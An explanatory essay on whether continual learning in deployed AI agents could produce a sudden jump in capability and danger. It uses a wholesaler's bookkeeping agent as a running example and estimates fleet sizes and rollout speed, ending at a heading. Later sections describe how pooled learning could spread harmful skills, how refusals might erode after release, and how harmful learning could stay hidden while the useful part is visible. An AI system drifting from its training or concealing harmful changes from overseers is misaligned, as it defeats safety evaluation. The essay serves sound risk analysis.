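# Would on-the-job learning make deployed AI agents suddenly more dangerous?

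## What would it mean for a deployed AI agent to learn on the job?

Continual learning, or on-the-job learning, means lasting updates to an AI system during deployment, while people are using it. Most AI agents do little of it. An agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, plus software that lets it act, for example by opening files, sending emails or entering figures in a ledger. The developer trains the model, releases it and then leaves it unchanged, so an agent that has done a job a thousand times starts the next one much as it started the first. Some writers think that if this limit were removed, millions of agents would improve at once and the danger from AI would jump. Others expect such learning to arrive in weak, narrow steps that people can anticipate. Much of the disagreement depends on which part of an agent changes when it learns, and on which other agents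 get the change.

### Training, release and the end of a session

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces in response to any input. The weights start out random. During training, a program shows the model huge amounts of text, compares its predictions with the words that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In later rounds, the developer rewards answers that human raters prefer or solutions that pass a test. The developer then stops training, and from release onwards the weights of a leading model stay fixed, as the publication Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*. A user who tells the model it did a good job doesn't change them.

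Customers work with a running copy of those fixed numbers. At each step the copy receives a stretch of text called the context window, which holds its instructions, the user's request and whatever has happened in the session so far. It then produces more text, the surrounding software carries out any action the text calls for, and the result goes into the context window for the next step. Each new session starts with a new context window.

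Suppose an accounts agent at a small wholesaler books a haulier's entire £1,240 invoice as shipping costs. The manager explains that £240 of it is a pallet deposit, which the haulier will refund when the pallets are returned, so it belongs in a separate account for money owed to the firm. The agent fixes the entry and gets the haulier's next four invoices right. This is in-context learning, in which the correction stays in the context window and affects everything the model produces after it, without changing the model's weights. When the session ends, the correction is lost unless it has been saved.

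How much is lost when a session ends depends on the kind of lesson. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI, describes writing essays with a language model, passage by passage. Its first suggestions are bad, but after he rewrites a paragraph himself and shows it the result, it begins to offer good ones a few paragraphs in. By the next session, it has lost that feel for his style. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and handing written instructions to the next, who has never touched the instrument. Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, argues that a few well-chosen samples of Patel's style, placed in the context at the start, ought to bring much of it back. Both could be right about different kinds of lesson. The pallet rule fits in a sentence, but a bookkeeper's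 sense that an invoice looks slightly off probably doesn't, and it isn't obvious that a folder of examples would convey it.

### Learning, and learning well

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, counts an agent as a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. This is close to a yes-or-no test, and even a coding agent that keeps a file of notes passes it. How well an agent learns is a matter of degree. They describe an effective continual learner as one that updates constantly, gains useful knowledge and abilities efficiently from those updates, and does not catastrophically forget what it could do before.

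Not everyone uses the term so broadly. Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, defines continual learning as changes to the weights that come from deployment, which would exclude the notes file. So one person can say that agents already learn continually and another that they can't, with no disagreement about any product. (Whether the broad definition picks out one ability or several is a dispute of its own.)

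Continual learning differs from the ordinary replacement of one model by the next because the model updates constantly. Unlike a bookkeeper, who learns something on most days at work, a model that its developer retrains once a year learns nothing between retrainings. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* makes the same distinction, and treats increasingly frequent model releases as faster publishing rather than continual learning.

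Efficiency here means sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves from a given amount of experience. The wholesaler's manager would expect to explain pallet deposits to a new employee once, perhaps twice. Patel puts the sample efficiency of today's models during training at about a millionth of a human's. The figure is rough, but the gap would matter even if he were off by a factor of a thousand. Models adjust much more efficiently within a session, as the four correct invoices on Monday suggest. The difficulty is keeping those adjustments after the session ends.

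Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. McCloskey and Cohen identified it in 1989, in networks that were tiny by present standards. A network uses the same weights for many skills. Training on a new task changes those weights to reduce errors on that task, and nothing in the basic procedure protects the old ones. If a developer trained the accounts agent only on pallet deposits for a week, the agent might become worse at VAT returns, and the firm might not find out until the end of the quarter. To reduce forgetting, developers can mix old material in with the new, penalise changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, or leave the original weights alone and train a small set of extra ones on top. Each method gives up some capacity to learn in order to preserve existing abilities.

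Accounts differ on how serious forgetting still is. According to Transformer, it is as inevitable in modern language models as it was in early networks, and some evidence suggests that larger models forget more. Lampinen, in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, argues that larger networks already trained on a lot of text show less interference between tasks, and that old knowledge often survives in a network that seems to have lost it, so a little retraining recovers it. He also points out that developers train every large language model in several very different stages, which wouldn't work if each stage wiped out the one before.

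That last argument seems the strongest on either side, since it rests on what developers do every day, but it doesn't fully apply to an agent at work. In those training stages, the developer picks the material and tests the result, whereas an agent handling a wholesaler's invoices would learn from them in whatever order suppliers send them. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* also warns that even a small round of extra training can damage abilities that nobody thought to test.

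### Five parts that can change

Subramani and colleagues list five parts of an agent that can be updated lastingly: the weights, the context window, the memory bank, the scaffold and the tools. Only a change to the weights alters the model itself. Wang (2026) observes in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?* that updates to the other four can make an agent better at its job without a new model.

The clearest working example of on-the-job learning through changes to a model's weights comes from Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on its customers' behaviour. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor's systems turn users' reactions into rewards and adjust the weights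 to increase those rewards. Cursor releases the new version to customers only if tests show no significant drop in performance. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

Composer is at least one exception to the rule that weights stay fixed after release. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* says that nobody yet ships true online weight updates from user data at scale. Given Composer, that claim holds only if "online" is read strictly, because Composer's weights change in batches, not after each conversation.

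The context window usually counts as temporary, but a window that never closed would be a lasting memory. In a 2026 essay, Patel makes the optimistic case that a window big enough for six months of work might make weight updates unnecessary, since employers often say a new hire takes six months to become productive. Some products have begun to carry work beyond a single session. Shivam, in *Chatbots to always-on AI*, describes OpenAI's Dots, introduced in September 2026, as agents with their own cloud computer that retain context across projects and keep working after the user has left. For now, long sessions still run into limits. The coding agent Claude Code compresses a long session into a summary, and Patel found that it would then undo improvements he had worked out with it, because the summary had left out the reason for them.

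A memory bank is a store outside the model from which the agent can load material later. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, part of the manual for Claude Code, describes a simple one. Users write a file of standing instructions, and the agent adds notes when they correct it or when it works out something useful. At the start of each session, the software loads the instructions and the first 200 lines of the notes' main file (or the first 25 kilobytes, if that is less). The agent opens more detailed files when it needs them. All of this is plain text that users can read, edit or delete, so safety researchers would call it a legible update. A model's weights, by contrast, are numbers such as −0.180 or 0.191, and Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* says that even a specialist would struggle to tell from them what the model does.

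The scaffold is the ordinary program that calls the model. It controls when the model plans, when it acts and what happens to its output in between. At the wholesaler, a lasting change to the scaffold might be a new step that checks every entry against the supplier's price list before it reaches the ledger. An agent can make such changes itself. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), a research system, rewrites its own code in response to its test results, which raised its score on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench from 17% to 53%.

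Tools are whatever the agent can use to affect the world or find things out, such as the ledger, the email account or a calculator. After Monday's correction, the accounts agent could write and keep a short program that pulls the deposit lines out of hauliers' invoices. From then on it would run the program instead of reasoning about pallets. A faulty program would also stay in use, and would misbook every invoice until someone noticed.

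### The same agent on Tuesday

On Tuesday morning another invoice arrives from the haulier, along with one from a brewery that includes a refundable deposit on kegs.

If the agent's weights are fixed and nothing was saved, it books both invoices entirely as costs. It is exactly as good at bookkeeping as it was at nine o'clock on Monday. The manager can repeat the explanation and the agent will improve just as quickly, but the improvement will again last only a day.

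With saved notes, the agent starts the session with a line giving the £12 pallet deposit and the account it belongs in. It will probably get the haulier's deposits right, but the notes are only more text in the context window, and Anthropic says strict compliance isn't guaranteed, especially when instructions are vague or contradictory. Whether it also gets the brewery's keg deposits right depends on how it worded the note. "Pallet deposits go in the other account" gives little help with kegs, but if the agent adds that the money comes back and so isn't a cost, a capable model can work out the rest. Notes can also come up where they are irrelevant. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* criticises Claude's memory for connecting a question about fruit flies to the user's job search.

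The same essay imagines an ideal agent whose weights change every night. With such an agent, a training program would turn Monday's correction into practice cases overnight and adjust the model on them, so the agent wouldn't need to load a note on Tuesday morning. If the training went well, the agent would treat keg deposits like pallet deposits without being prompted, because the training changed how it handles refundable money in general. But it may be less reliable on the £12.

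A test by researchers at Georgia Tech offers some evidence for that last point. They used a method called Synapse to train new facts into existing models. They invented elections, disasters and football results for 2030 to 2035, so that no model could have seen the answers before, and had a second language model write news articles and practice questions about them. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, Llama 3.1 then answered 73.67% of questions correctly, compared with 63.32% using one of the best rival methods, and the advantage was most noticeable on questions that required connecting several events. But the retrained models sometimes did worse on exact figures, such as the wind speed of an imaginary hurricane, where a plain database lookup still beat them. This was a controlled test with invented facts rather than corrections to a working agent, but the results suggest that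 an accounts agent should store general principles in its weights and keep exact figures, such as prices, in its notes.

Cursor's method would not produce this result for the wholesaler. Jackson and colleagues say their training signal is noisy and needs large batches to show any progress, so one manager's remark about pallets would have no noticeable effect among the billions of tokens. The closest option for a single firm today is low-rank adaptation, which adds a small set of extra weights on top of a fixed model. Google offers it to customers who want to adjust its Gemini models. Transformer compares it to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can amend a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

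### One agent or ten thousand

So far the accounts agent has been a single running copy, or instance, working for one wholesaler. Suppose ten thousand firms rent the same agent. Every instance has the same weights but its own context and notes. All the running instances of one developer's model make up its fleet. With fixed weights, its instances share mistakes as well as abilities, so a mistake the agent made at the wholesaler on Monday is liable to recur at any other firm that pays deposits on pallets.

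What the wholesaler's manager taught the agent can stay at that firm. Claude Code stores the agent's own notes on one machine and does not copy them to others. A team can share a file of instructions along with its code, and a company can impose one on all its staff, but neither method shares the lesson with other companies. For it to reach the other 9,999 firms, someone has to pool it, which means combining what many instances have learned so that all of them can use it. Patel considers this the great difference between AI systems and people. A human bookkeeper learns one job at one firm, whereas copies of a model could merge what they learn, so a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy at once.

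An instance can learn without its learning being pooled. One with excellent notes might become the best bookkeeper the wholesaler has ever had while the rest of the fleet gains nothing. Composer is closer to the reverse case. It learns little from any single conversation, but faint signals from a great many users go into one set of weights, and the customers who get the next version get everything it learned. Even so, Cursor can choose how widely an update spreads. It is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, and an update to one of those could be limited to that organisation.

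## Why do some people expect a sudden jump?

A model that merged everything its copies had learned would be something new, but it might appear slowly, and it might be harmless. To get from pooled learning to a sudden rise in danger takes five premises:

1. Fixed weights are the main thing holding agents back.
2. Lasting learning arrives in a strong form, close to that of a good employee.
3. It reaches the whole fleet at once.
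4. The instances pool what they learn.
5. The gain becomes danger before anyone can respond.

The writers who come closest to this argument each supply only part of it. An argument with this many steps is also easy to overrate. Someone who gave each of the five premises a 70% chance, and treated them as independent, would put all five together at about 17%. The premises aren't independent (a very strong learner would probably also be good at using what other copies had learned), so 17% is probably too low for someone with those views, though it is far below the 70% given to each premise.

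### What holds agents back

Patel's June 2025 essay is based largely on his own experience. He had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast, to tidy transcripts or pick out clips to post, and he rated the results five out of ten. He still pays a person to rewrite transcripts, although a model can technically do it, because the model can't improve over time or learn his preferences. He concludes that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two Anthropic researchers he had interviewed, thought instead that even without further progress, companies could collect enough data on each kind of office job to automate them all within five years.

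Others share Patel's view. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, by Lampinen, reports a growing sense that continual learning is one of the areas where the gap between people and AI is largest. But two responses in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* cast doubt on how much this gap limits AI's usefulness. Mowshowitz thinks firms would rebuild their work around what models can already do, and that this alone would transform the economy. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks something other than the inability to learn on the job limits AI on most useful tasks. His example was programming, where the agents of mid-2025 couldn't match a human given three hours, usually because they got confused or handled the task badly.

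Progress since then is evidence against the view that fixed weights are the main obstacle. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, judged by how long the task would take a person. In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026), Samuel Knoche cites METR's finding that this length doubled about every seven months over six years, and perhaps every four or five months from 2024. Nearly all of that progress happened with fixed weights, so developers must have been removing some other limit.

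Fixed weights could still become the main limit later. Knoche points out that when an agent keeps summarising its context on a long task, errors accumulate with each summary. Patel ran into such errors with Claude Code. METR's tests also cover software and reasoning, where knowing a particular firm probably matters less than it does in bookkeeping. An agent that can already do a week's work competently might be held back mainly by not knowing how this wholesaler likes things done. The premise looks half right, and more so for some jobs than others.

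### Why it might arrive in strong form

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024, and then founded Safe Superintelligence (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). In *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel asked him why people learn so much better than models do. Sutskever answered that evolution might explain why people are good at seeing and moving, since their ancestors needed those skills for millions of years, but it can't easily explain their ability in mathematics or programming, which are too recent. He infers that people have a better method of learning, and that AI researchers have yet to find some principle behind it. He said he had ideas about it that he couldn't discuss.

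If the obstacle is one missing principle, discovering it could change things quickly. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a similar point in response to Patel's essay. He called continual learning the kind of limitation that holds until somebody finds a "magic trick". His example was using rewards to train models to reason step by step before they answer. Patel draws the opposite lesson from the same case, because two years passed between the releases of GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model of this kind. Mowshowitz replies that developers spent most of that time coming up with the idea and committing to it. He estimates that full implementation took about four months once they knew it worked.

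Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives another reason to expect on-the-job learning to arrive quickly. He thinks AI systems will soon do much of the programming in AI research, and then the research itself, so an advance that seems due in 2032 would come within months. In mid-2025 he gave even odds of flexible on-the-job learning by the end of 2028, while Patel's even-odds date for learning as good as a person's was 2032. If Kokotajlo is right, though, on-the-job learning would be a product of faster AI research, and the automated research would be the bigger cause of any jump.

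Knoche's reason has to do with what models already have. Their weights hold more facts and skills than a person could acquire in several lifetimes, and their context windows can hold a 300-page book with every word available. He compares the lack of any path from one to the other to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories but can't form new ones that last. Both stores are already enormous, so a working connection between them might release a lot of ability at once. That is the overhang in his title. (It differs from a deployment overhang, which is a large fleet already in place, so that a new ability takes effect at scale without a slow build-up.)

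He finds signs of such a connection in two designs by the same Google researchers. Titans has a memory module that adjusts its own weights while the model is running, whenever it encounters something surprising. Hope divides its weights into blocks that change at different speeds, so that a new lesson can go into the fast ones and gradually affect the slow ones. In one experiment, the researchers had models learn two languages in succession, Manchu and Kalamang. With ordinary in-context learning, performance on the first language collapsed once the second was introduced. A version with three levels of memory performed nearly as well as it had with one language.

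These results are encouraging, but they come from small models. The largest Titans experiment used 760 million weights and the largest Hope model 1.3 billion, and Knoche says it isn't clear whether either method will scale. A reader of his post thinks the main obstacle is a lack of suitable data, because models train on books and PDFs, which rarely show anyone failing, getting feedback and improving. If that is right, models would get better at learning as developers collected better records of people learning, and the improvement might be gradual.

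### Three thousand lifetimes

Greenblatt's reply to Patel contains the clearest numerical case for what a strong form could do. It uses a unit called the FLOP, which is a single arithmetic operation. Greenblatt guesses that a human lifetime of thinking and learning takes the equivalent of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and he expected developers soon to train models with 10²⁷. The ratio is

10²⁷ ÷ (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300.

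If someone found a method that learned as much from each experience as the best human learners do, and used no more computation to do so than a brain does, a single training run could give one model about 3,300 lifetimes of learning. Greenblatt concludes that developers would then have enough computing power to get vastly superhuman systems more or less immediately.

Greenblatt doesn't offer this as a forecast. He expects developers to automate AI research before they build models that learn as well as the best human learners. They would make up for inefficient learning with practice environments, more data and a lot of computation. He concludes from the arithmetic that, until models match those learners, they will either learn less from each experience than people do or need much more computation to learn as much.

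The number of lifetimes of experience in a training run depends on how much computation the new method needs per experience. If it needed 100 times as much as a brain, the same run would cover 33 lifetimes. At 3,300 times, it would cover one. The estimate for the brain could also be wrong. Sutskever told Patel that human neurons might do more computation than people think. If the true figure were a thousand times higher, the training run would use only about three times as much computation as a brain does in a lifetime.

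More learning also may not produce proportionally more ability. Nobody has observed the effect of 3,300 lifetimes of study, and the last thousand might add very little. An AI system would also need a source of experience. A computer can generate practice problems for mathematics, but to learn the habits of hauliers and breweries, an AI system would have to work with them.

### Learning every job at once

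Patel's argument differs most from Greenblatt's on where the learning happens. In Greenblatt's arithmetic, it could all take place inside a data centre before release, whereas Patel expects models to learn on the job. He wrote in June 2025 that once developers solve continual learning, there will be a "huge discontinuity" in the value of the models, and perhaps "a broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

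An intelligence explosion usually means a loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still. Patel's version only requires copies of a model to pool what they learn in different jobs. He thinks the model could come to function as a superintelligence without anyone improving the underlying algorithm. Experience would build up quickly, since ten thousand bookkeeping agents working for a year would put in as many years of bookkeeping as 250 people do in forty-year careers.

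His claim is about what the models would be worth and what they could do, not how dangerous they would be. He expected companies to release weak early versions first rather than make one dramatic launch, and he has since argued against runaway gains from pooling.

Sutskever's version is similar, but he is less sure about the speed. He told Patel he would rather build something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", a brilliant student who knows rather little and then learns to be a programmer or a doctor. Its deployment would include a period of trial and error. He thinks people are wrong to picture advanced AI as a finished mind that can already do everything. Patel asked whether pooling what many such learners had learned would cause an intelligence explosion. Sutskever replied that very rapid economic growth was possible. He said there would be strong pressure to use an efficient worker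 everywhere if companies could copy it, but the world is large, its parts move at different speeds, and some countries will have stricter rules.

Sutskever doesn't expect one model to end up with every job. He thinks companies would specialise, with one having the best AI for litigation and another the best for some other complicated work, because a rival wouldn't want to pay to learn it all again. Patel objected that a company with the first human-like learner could put an instance on every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but kept to his intuition. It's hard to see what evidence could settle this yet, since no company has such a learner.

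Companies run models cheaply by sending many users' requests through the same weights at the same time. If every user's copy had its own changing weights, much of that saving would disappear. Knoche therefore expects the first uses of weight-based learning to be updates that a company computes separately and shares across many users. If he is right, the cheapest way to change weights would also spread a lesson most widely, which helps the case for a sudden jump because many users would get the upgrade together.

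### How often technologies jump

Estimating how likely a jump is requires a way to measure it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls an advance a discontinuity if it pushes some measure of progress well above the past trend. Its size is the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce the same improvement. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) gives an example. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

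The group examined 38 trends, including the heights of buildings, the power of explosives and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It called a discontinuity large if it was worth at least a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the break obvious. Twelve of the trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust discontinuity. On average, each trend had about 0.001 of these a year, or roughly a 1% chance of one in any decade. Even this is probably too high for an ordinary technology, because the researchers looked where they expected to find jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate count, in which 12 of 50 technologies had a "big" discontinuity. For comparison, its author supposes that a third of those would pass the stricter test, which would be 8% of the technologies.

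The AI trends in AI Impacts' collection were smoother than their reputation. Ratings of the best chess programs had no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. Neither did image recognition in 2012, when AlexNet, a system that Sutskever helped to create, did much to start the present boom in AI. (There were only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with.)

Gradual improvement can sometimes produce a sudden jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how the speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could go about as fast as a record-breaking liner of 1909, but it couldn't fly nearly far enough. Planes got faster for sixteen years without affecting the record. When one could fly the distance, it crossed at about four times the speed of the best liner, and all those years of improvement showed up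 in the record at once.

Agents could follow the same pattern if firms can't give an agent a whole job until it can learn the job. Years of progress in reasoning would then add little to its value until lasting learning arrived, and a great deal afterwards. This seems a better argument for a jump in value than the claim that intelligence is special. But an agent that can do half a bookkeeper's work is worth paying for, whereas a plane that could fly only halfway across the Atlantic was no use for crossing it. AI Impacts also argues that developers spend heavily to reach a threshold that promises a large reward. Buyers then get something much better that also costs much more, so the jump in value for money is smaller.

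A technology can bring a sudden jump even if its first version works poorly, as the first transatlantic telegraph cable did in 1858. AI Impacts counts the cable as 2,085 years of progress in the speed of sending a short message. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, a ship was faster for messages over about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after roughly a month. Patel could therefore be right to expect both a sudden jump and a broken first attempt, depending on what one measures.

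AI Impacts gives less weight to the fact that developers can copy an AI system cheaply, since they can do the same with any software. Its example is a new audio player, which mostly replaces slightly worse ones that people already have. Mass copying can amplify a jump that has some other cause, but it can't easily create one. For agents, the number of deployed copies therefore matters only if the new form of learning is much better than the notes and retraining it replaces.

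### Gradual progress can still be unsafe

The low base rate for discontinuities is less reassuring than it seems because AI progress is already fast. METR's measure of task length doubled about every seven months, so ten years on that trend would multiply it by about 145,000. An advance that took agents overnight from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working month would multiply it by only about 21. That jump equals about two and a half years of progress, far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for even a moderate discontinuity, but the people supervising those agents would probably still find it sudden.

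AI Impacts notes that if AI systems sped up AI research, each step might be only slightly faster than the last, but the whole could still look much like a discontinuity to people living through it. The group doubts that such a feedback loop would run unusually fast or far, but it considers the question open.

Steady progress gives people intermediate systems to study, including some that misbehave too clumsily to do much damage. This is an advantage if people do study them and act on what they find. But a slow rise in ability can still end with systems that nobody can control.

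### From a better bookkeeper to a more dangerous one

Suppose Patel is right about value, and the accounts agent becomes as good as a bookkeeper with twenty years' experience. It would still need other abilities or more access to do serious harm, and it could gain these partly because it had become useful. A manager who trusts the agent might let it pay invoices without approval, and then let it change suppliers' bank details. In a fleet, thousands of managers might make the same decision in the same month. Other instances might meanwhile be learning to find faults in computer systems or to persuade people, and pooling could spread those skills to instances that don't need them for their work.

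Something must also direct these abilities towards harm. That could be a person with bad intentions or a failure of alignment, meaning that the AI system doesn't act as its developers and users intend. Knoche adds that learning after release could cause such a failure. Before they release a model, developers train it to refuse certain requests. If it keeps learning afterwards, what it classes as deception or harm could shift, and it might no longer recognise a request that it used to refuse. He worries that this new way of learning, whose alignment properties researchers understand poorly, would arrive at the same time as a step change in general ability.

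Sutskever puts more weight on how capable a system is. "The whole problem is the power," he told Patel. He thinks people might dislike the results of a sufficiently powerful system even if it single-mindedly pursued a sensible-sounding goal. He would like some cap on the most powerful systems but doesn't know how to impose one.

Finally, the harm has to happen before people can prevent it. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote at a conference on the subject, warns that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single model that doesn't change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* notes that government institutes currently test fixed models, so a result holds until the next update. With constant updates, an agent might differ slightly from the version that passed the test only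 days earlier.

A jump in value would be a warning, however, because companies and governments would notice if agents suddenly became worth employing in place of experienced staff. Sutskever predicts that AI companies will become far more cautious once their systems feel powerful, and that governments and the public will want to act. The danger would arrive first only if the learning moved faster than that reaction, or if the harmful part of the learning stayed hidden while the useful part was visible.

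## How quickly could one upgrade reach every deployed agent?

An upgrade could reach every agent that runs on its developer's own servers within a day or two, possibly before people can respond to it. It can spread this quickly because the servers are already running and customers have already signed up and connected their agents to ledgers, email accounts and code. This creates a deployment overhang, in which a better set of weights can use all of that access from its first hour. The size of the overhang is harder to estimate, as is whether agents that learn could run on the same chips at the same cost.

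### From a saved file to every answer

A training program saves a model's weights in a file called a checkpoint. If the checkpoint passes the developer's tests, engineers copy it to the data centres, where each server loads it into its chips' memory. A load balancer sends each request to a server with spare capacity. To change versions, engineers typically start some servers on the new checkpoint, send them a growing share of the requests, and switch the remaining servers over if nothing goes wrong.

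The customer doesn't have to change anything to get the upgrade. Unless the wholesaler has arranged to stay on a fixed version, its accounts agent keeps sending text to the same address, but different weights produce the answers. The switch could happen while the agent is halfway through an invoice.

Copying the upgrade is quick. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each takes up 140 gigabytes. Over a link that carries 10 gigabytes a second, it arrives in 14 seconds, and servers that already have it can send it to others. Testing and caution therefore take up most of the time in a rollout, and a developer in a hurry can cut both.

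Downloaded models don't change together like this. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3, and run it on their own machines. If the wholesaler ran Llama on its own computer, Meta couldn't alter that copy. It would keep the same weights until someone at the firm downloaded a replacement, checked that the invoices were still correct and restarted the agent. Ten thousand firms would do this on different dates, and some would never do it.

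It isn't clear how much of the world's AI runs this way. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, much of the world's AI computing capacity lies outside the leading developers, and open-weight models probably use some of it. These models also tend to get new abilities later, and a May 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts them four months behind the best closed models. A breakthrough at one leading developer could therefore reach its own agents in days, but would probably take months to reach agents running on open-weight models.

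### What "millions of agents" counts

"Every deployed agent" can refer to people, running programs or an amount of work, and the totals differ widely. The largest is the number of people. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

Most of those people chat with a model and have no agent working for them. Codex is OpenAI's tool for handing whole tasks to agents. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active individual users had used it in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of those on business accounts. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than 5 million weekly Codex users in June.

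Even 5 million users don't mean 5 million agents at work at any given moment. The median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on 11 June, the day Johnston and colleagues report on. If all 5 million weekly users had matched that every day, the average number of agents running at once would have been

5,000,000 × 2.5 ÷ 24 ≈ 520,000.

The typical outside user runs Codex much less than an OpenAI employee does, although a few heavy users pull the average up. OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile run about 71 hours of agent work a day, or roughly three agents around the clock. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found that 84% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's rival tool, ran at most one or two agents at a time. A few hundred thousand seems a reasonable guess for the number of Codex agents running at once in mid-2026.

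About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. If Codex's 5 million users worked like that, they would have over 13 million agents running at busy times. They are unlikely to do so soon, since the median researcher's use in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

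The best-known figure in the millions measures an amount of work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that in autumn 2025 OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a common unit). From this and figures on ChatGPT's use, it estimates that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. To get a number of workers, it divides by the number of tokens in a day's human work, and the result depends heavily on how one counts those tokens. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would make GPT-5 equal to about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a working day's worth of METR's tasks, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers.

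Epoch AI combines the two methods into an estimate of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. A different method, which compares the chips' computing power with a brain's, gives about 100,000. All these figures cover only the tasks that GPT-5 could already do, so 7 million digital workers couldn't replace 7 million employees.

OpenAI has grown since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Anthropic 1.19 million. OpenAI split its computing power that year roughly equally between research and serving users. Half of OpenAI's total, about 870,000 H100 equivalents, would support nearly 13 million digital workers if the tokens needed per worker hadn't changed. A leading developer's chips could therefore support millions of agents,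 but probably fewer than that are at work at once.

Computing capacity also limits the overhang. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, summarised in Epoch AI's list, Emberson and Sevilla estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If an upgrade made agents much more useful, customers would want more of them than the servers could run. A developer that split its chips evenly between research and running agents could at most double its fleet by giving up research. Further growth would require new chips or ways to run the model with less computing power. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that both will come quickly, and that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power. This prediction is about systems that don't exist yet, and it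 depends on large gains in efficiency.

### One set of weights or a million

Suppose a million firms each rent one agent, all built on the same model with 70 billion weights. How many of these agents can receive a lesson, and at what cost, depends on which weights change.

| What the developer updates | Extra data for each firm | Total for a million firms |
|---|---|---|
| One set of weights that all firms share | None | 140 gigabytes |
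| A small add-on for each firm | 0.41 gigabytes | 0.41 petabytes |
| A full set of weights for each agent | 140 gigabytes | 140 petabytes |

(A petabyte is a million gigabytes. The first total is for the master file, which each group of servers also has to copy.)

The add-on in the table uses low-rank adaptation, the sticky-note method from earlier. Most of a model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. In Llama 3 70B, a typical one has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, so it contains about 67 million weights. Low-rank adaptation leaves this matrix, W, as it is and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

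W + BA,

where B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they contain 262,144 numbers, so training has to adjust only those. Doing the same for all the main matrices in the model adds about 207 million weights, which take up 0.41 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A larger add-on could hold more, and its size would grow in proportion to the 16.

A large cloud company could store 140 petabytes on disk. Chip memory is the harder limit, because an agent's weights have to be in it while the agent works. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so each full set of weights needs at least two chips, and a million agents with separate weights, all working at once, would need at least two million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in total at the end of 2025. The comparison is rough, since Epoch's unit measures computing power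 and newer chips have more memory, but it suggests that today's fleet of agents couldn't simply switch to a full set of weights each.

### Why shared weights are cheap to run

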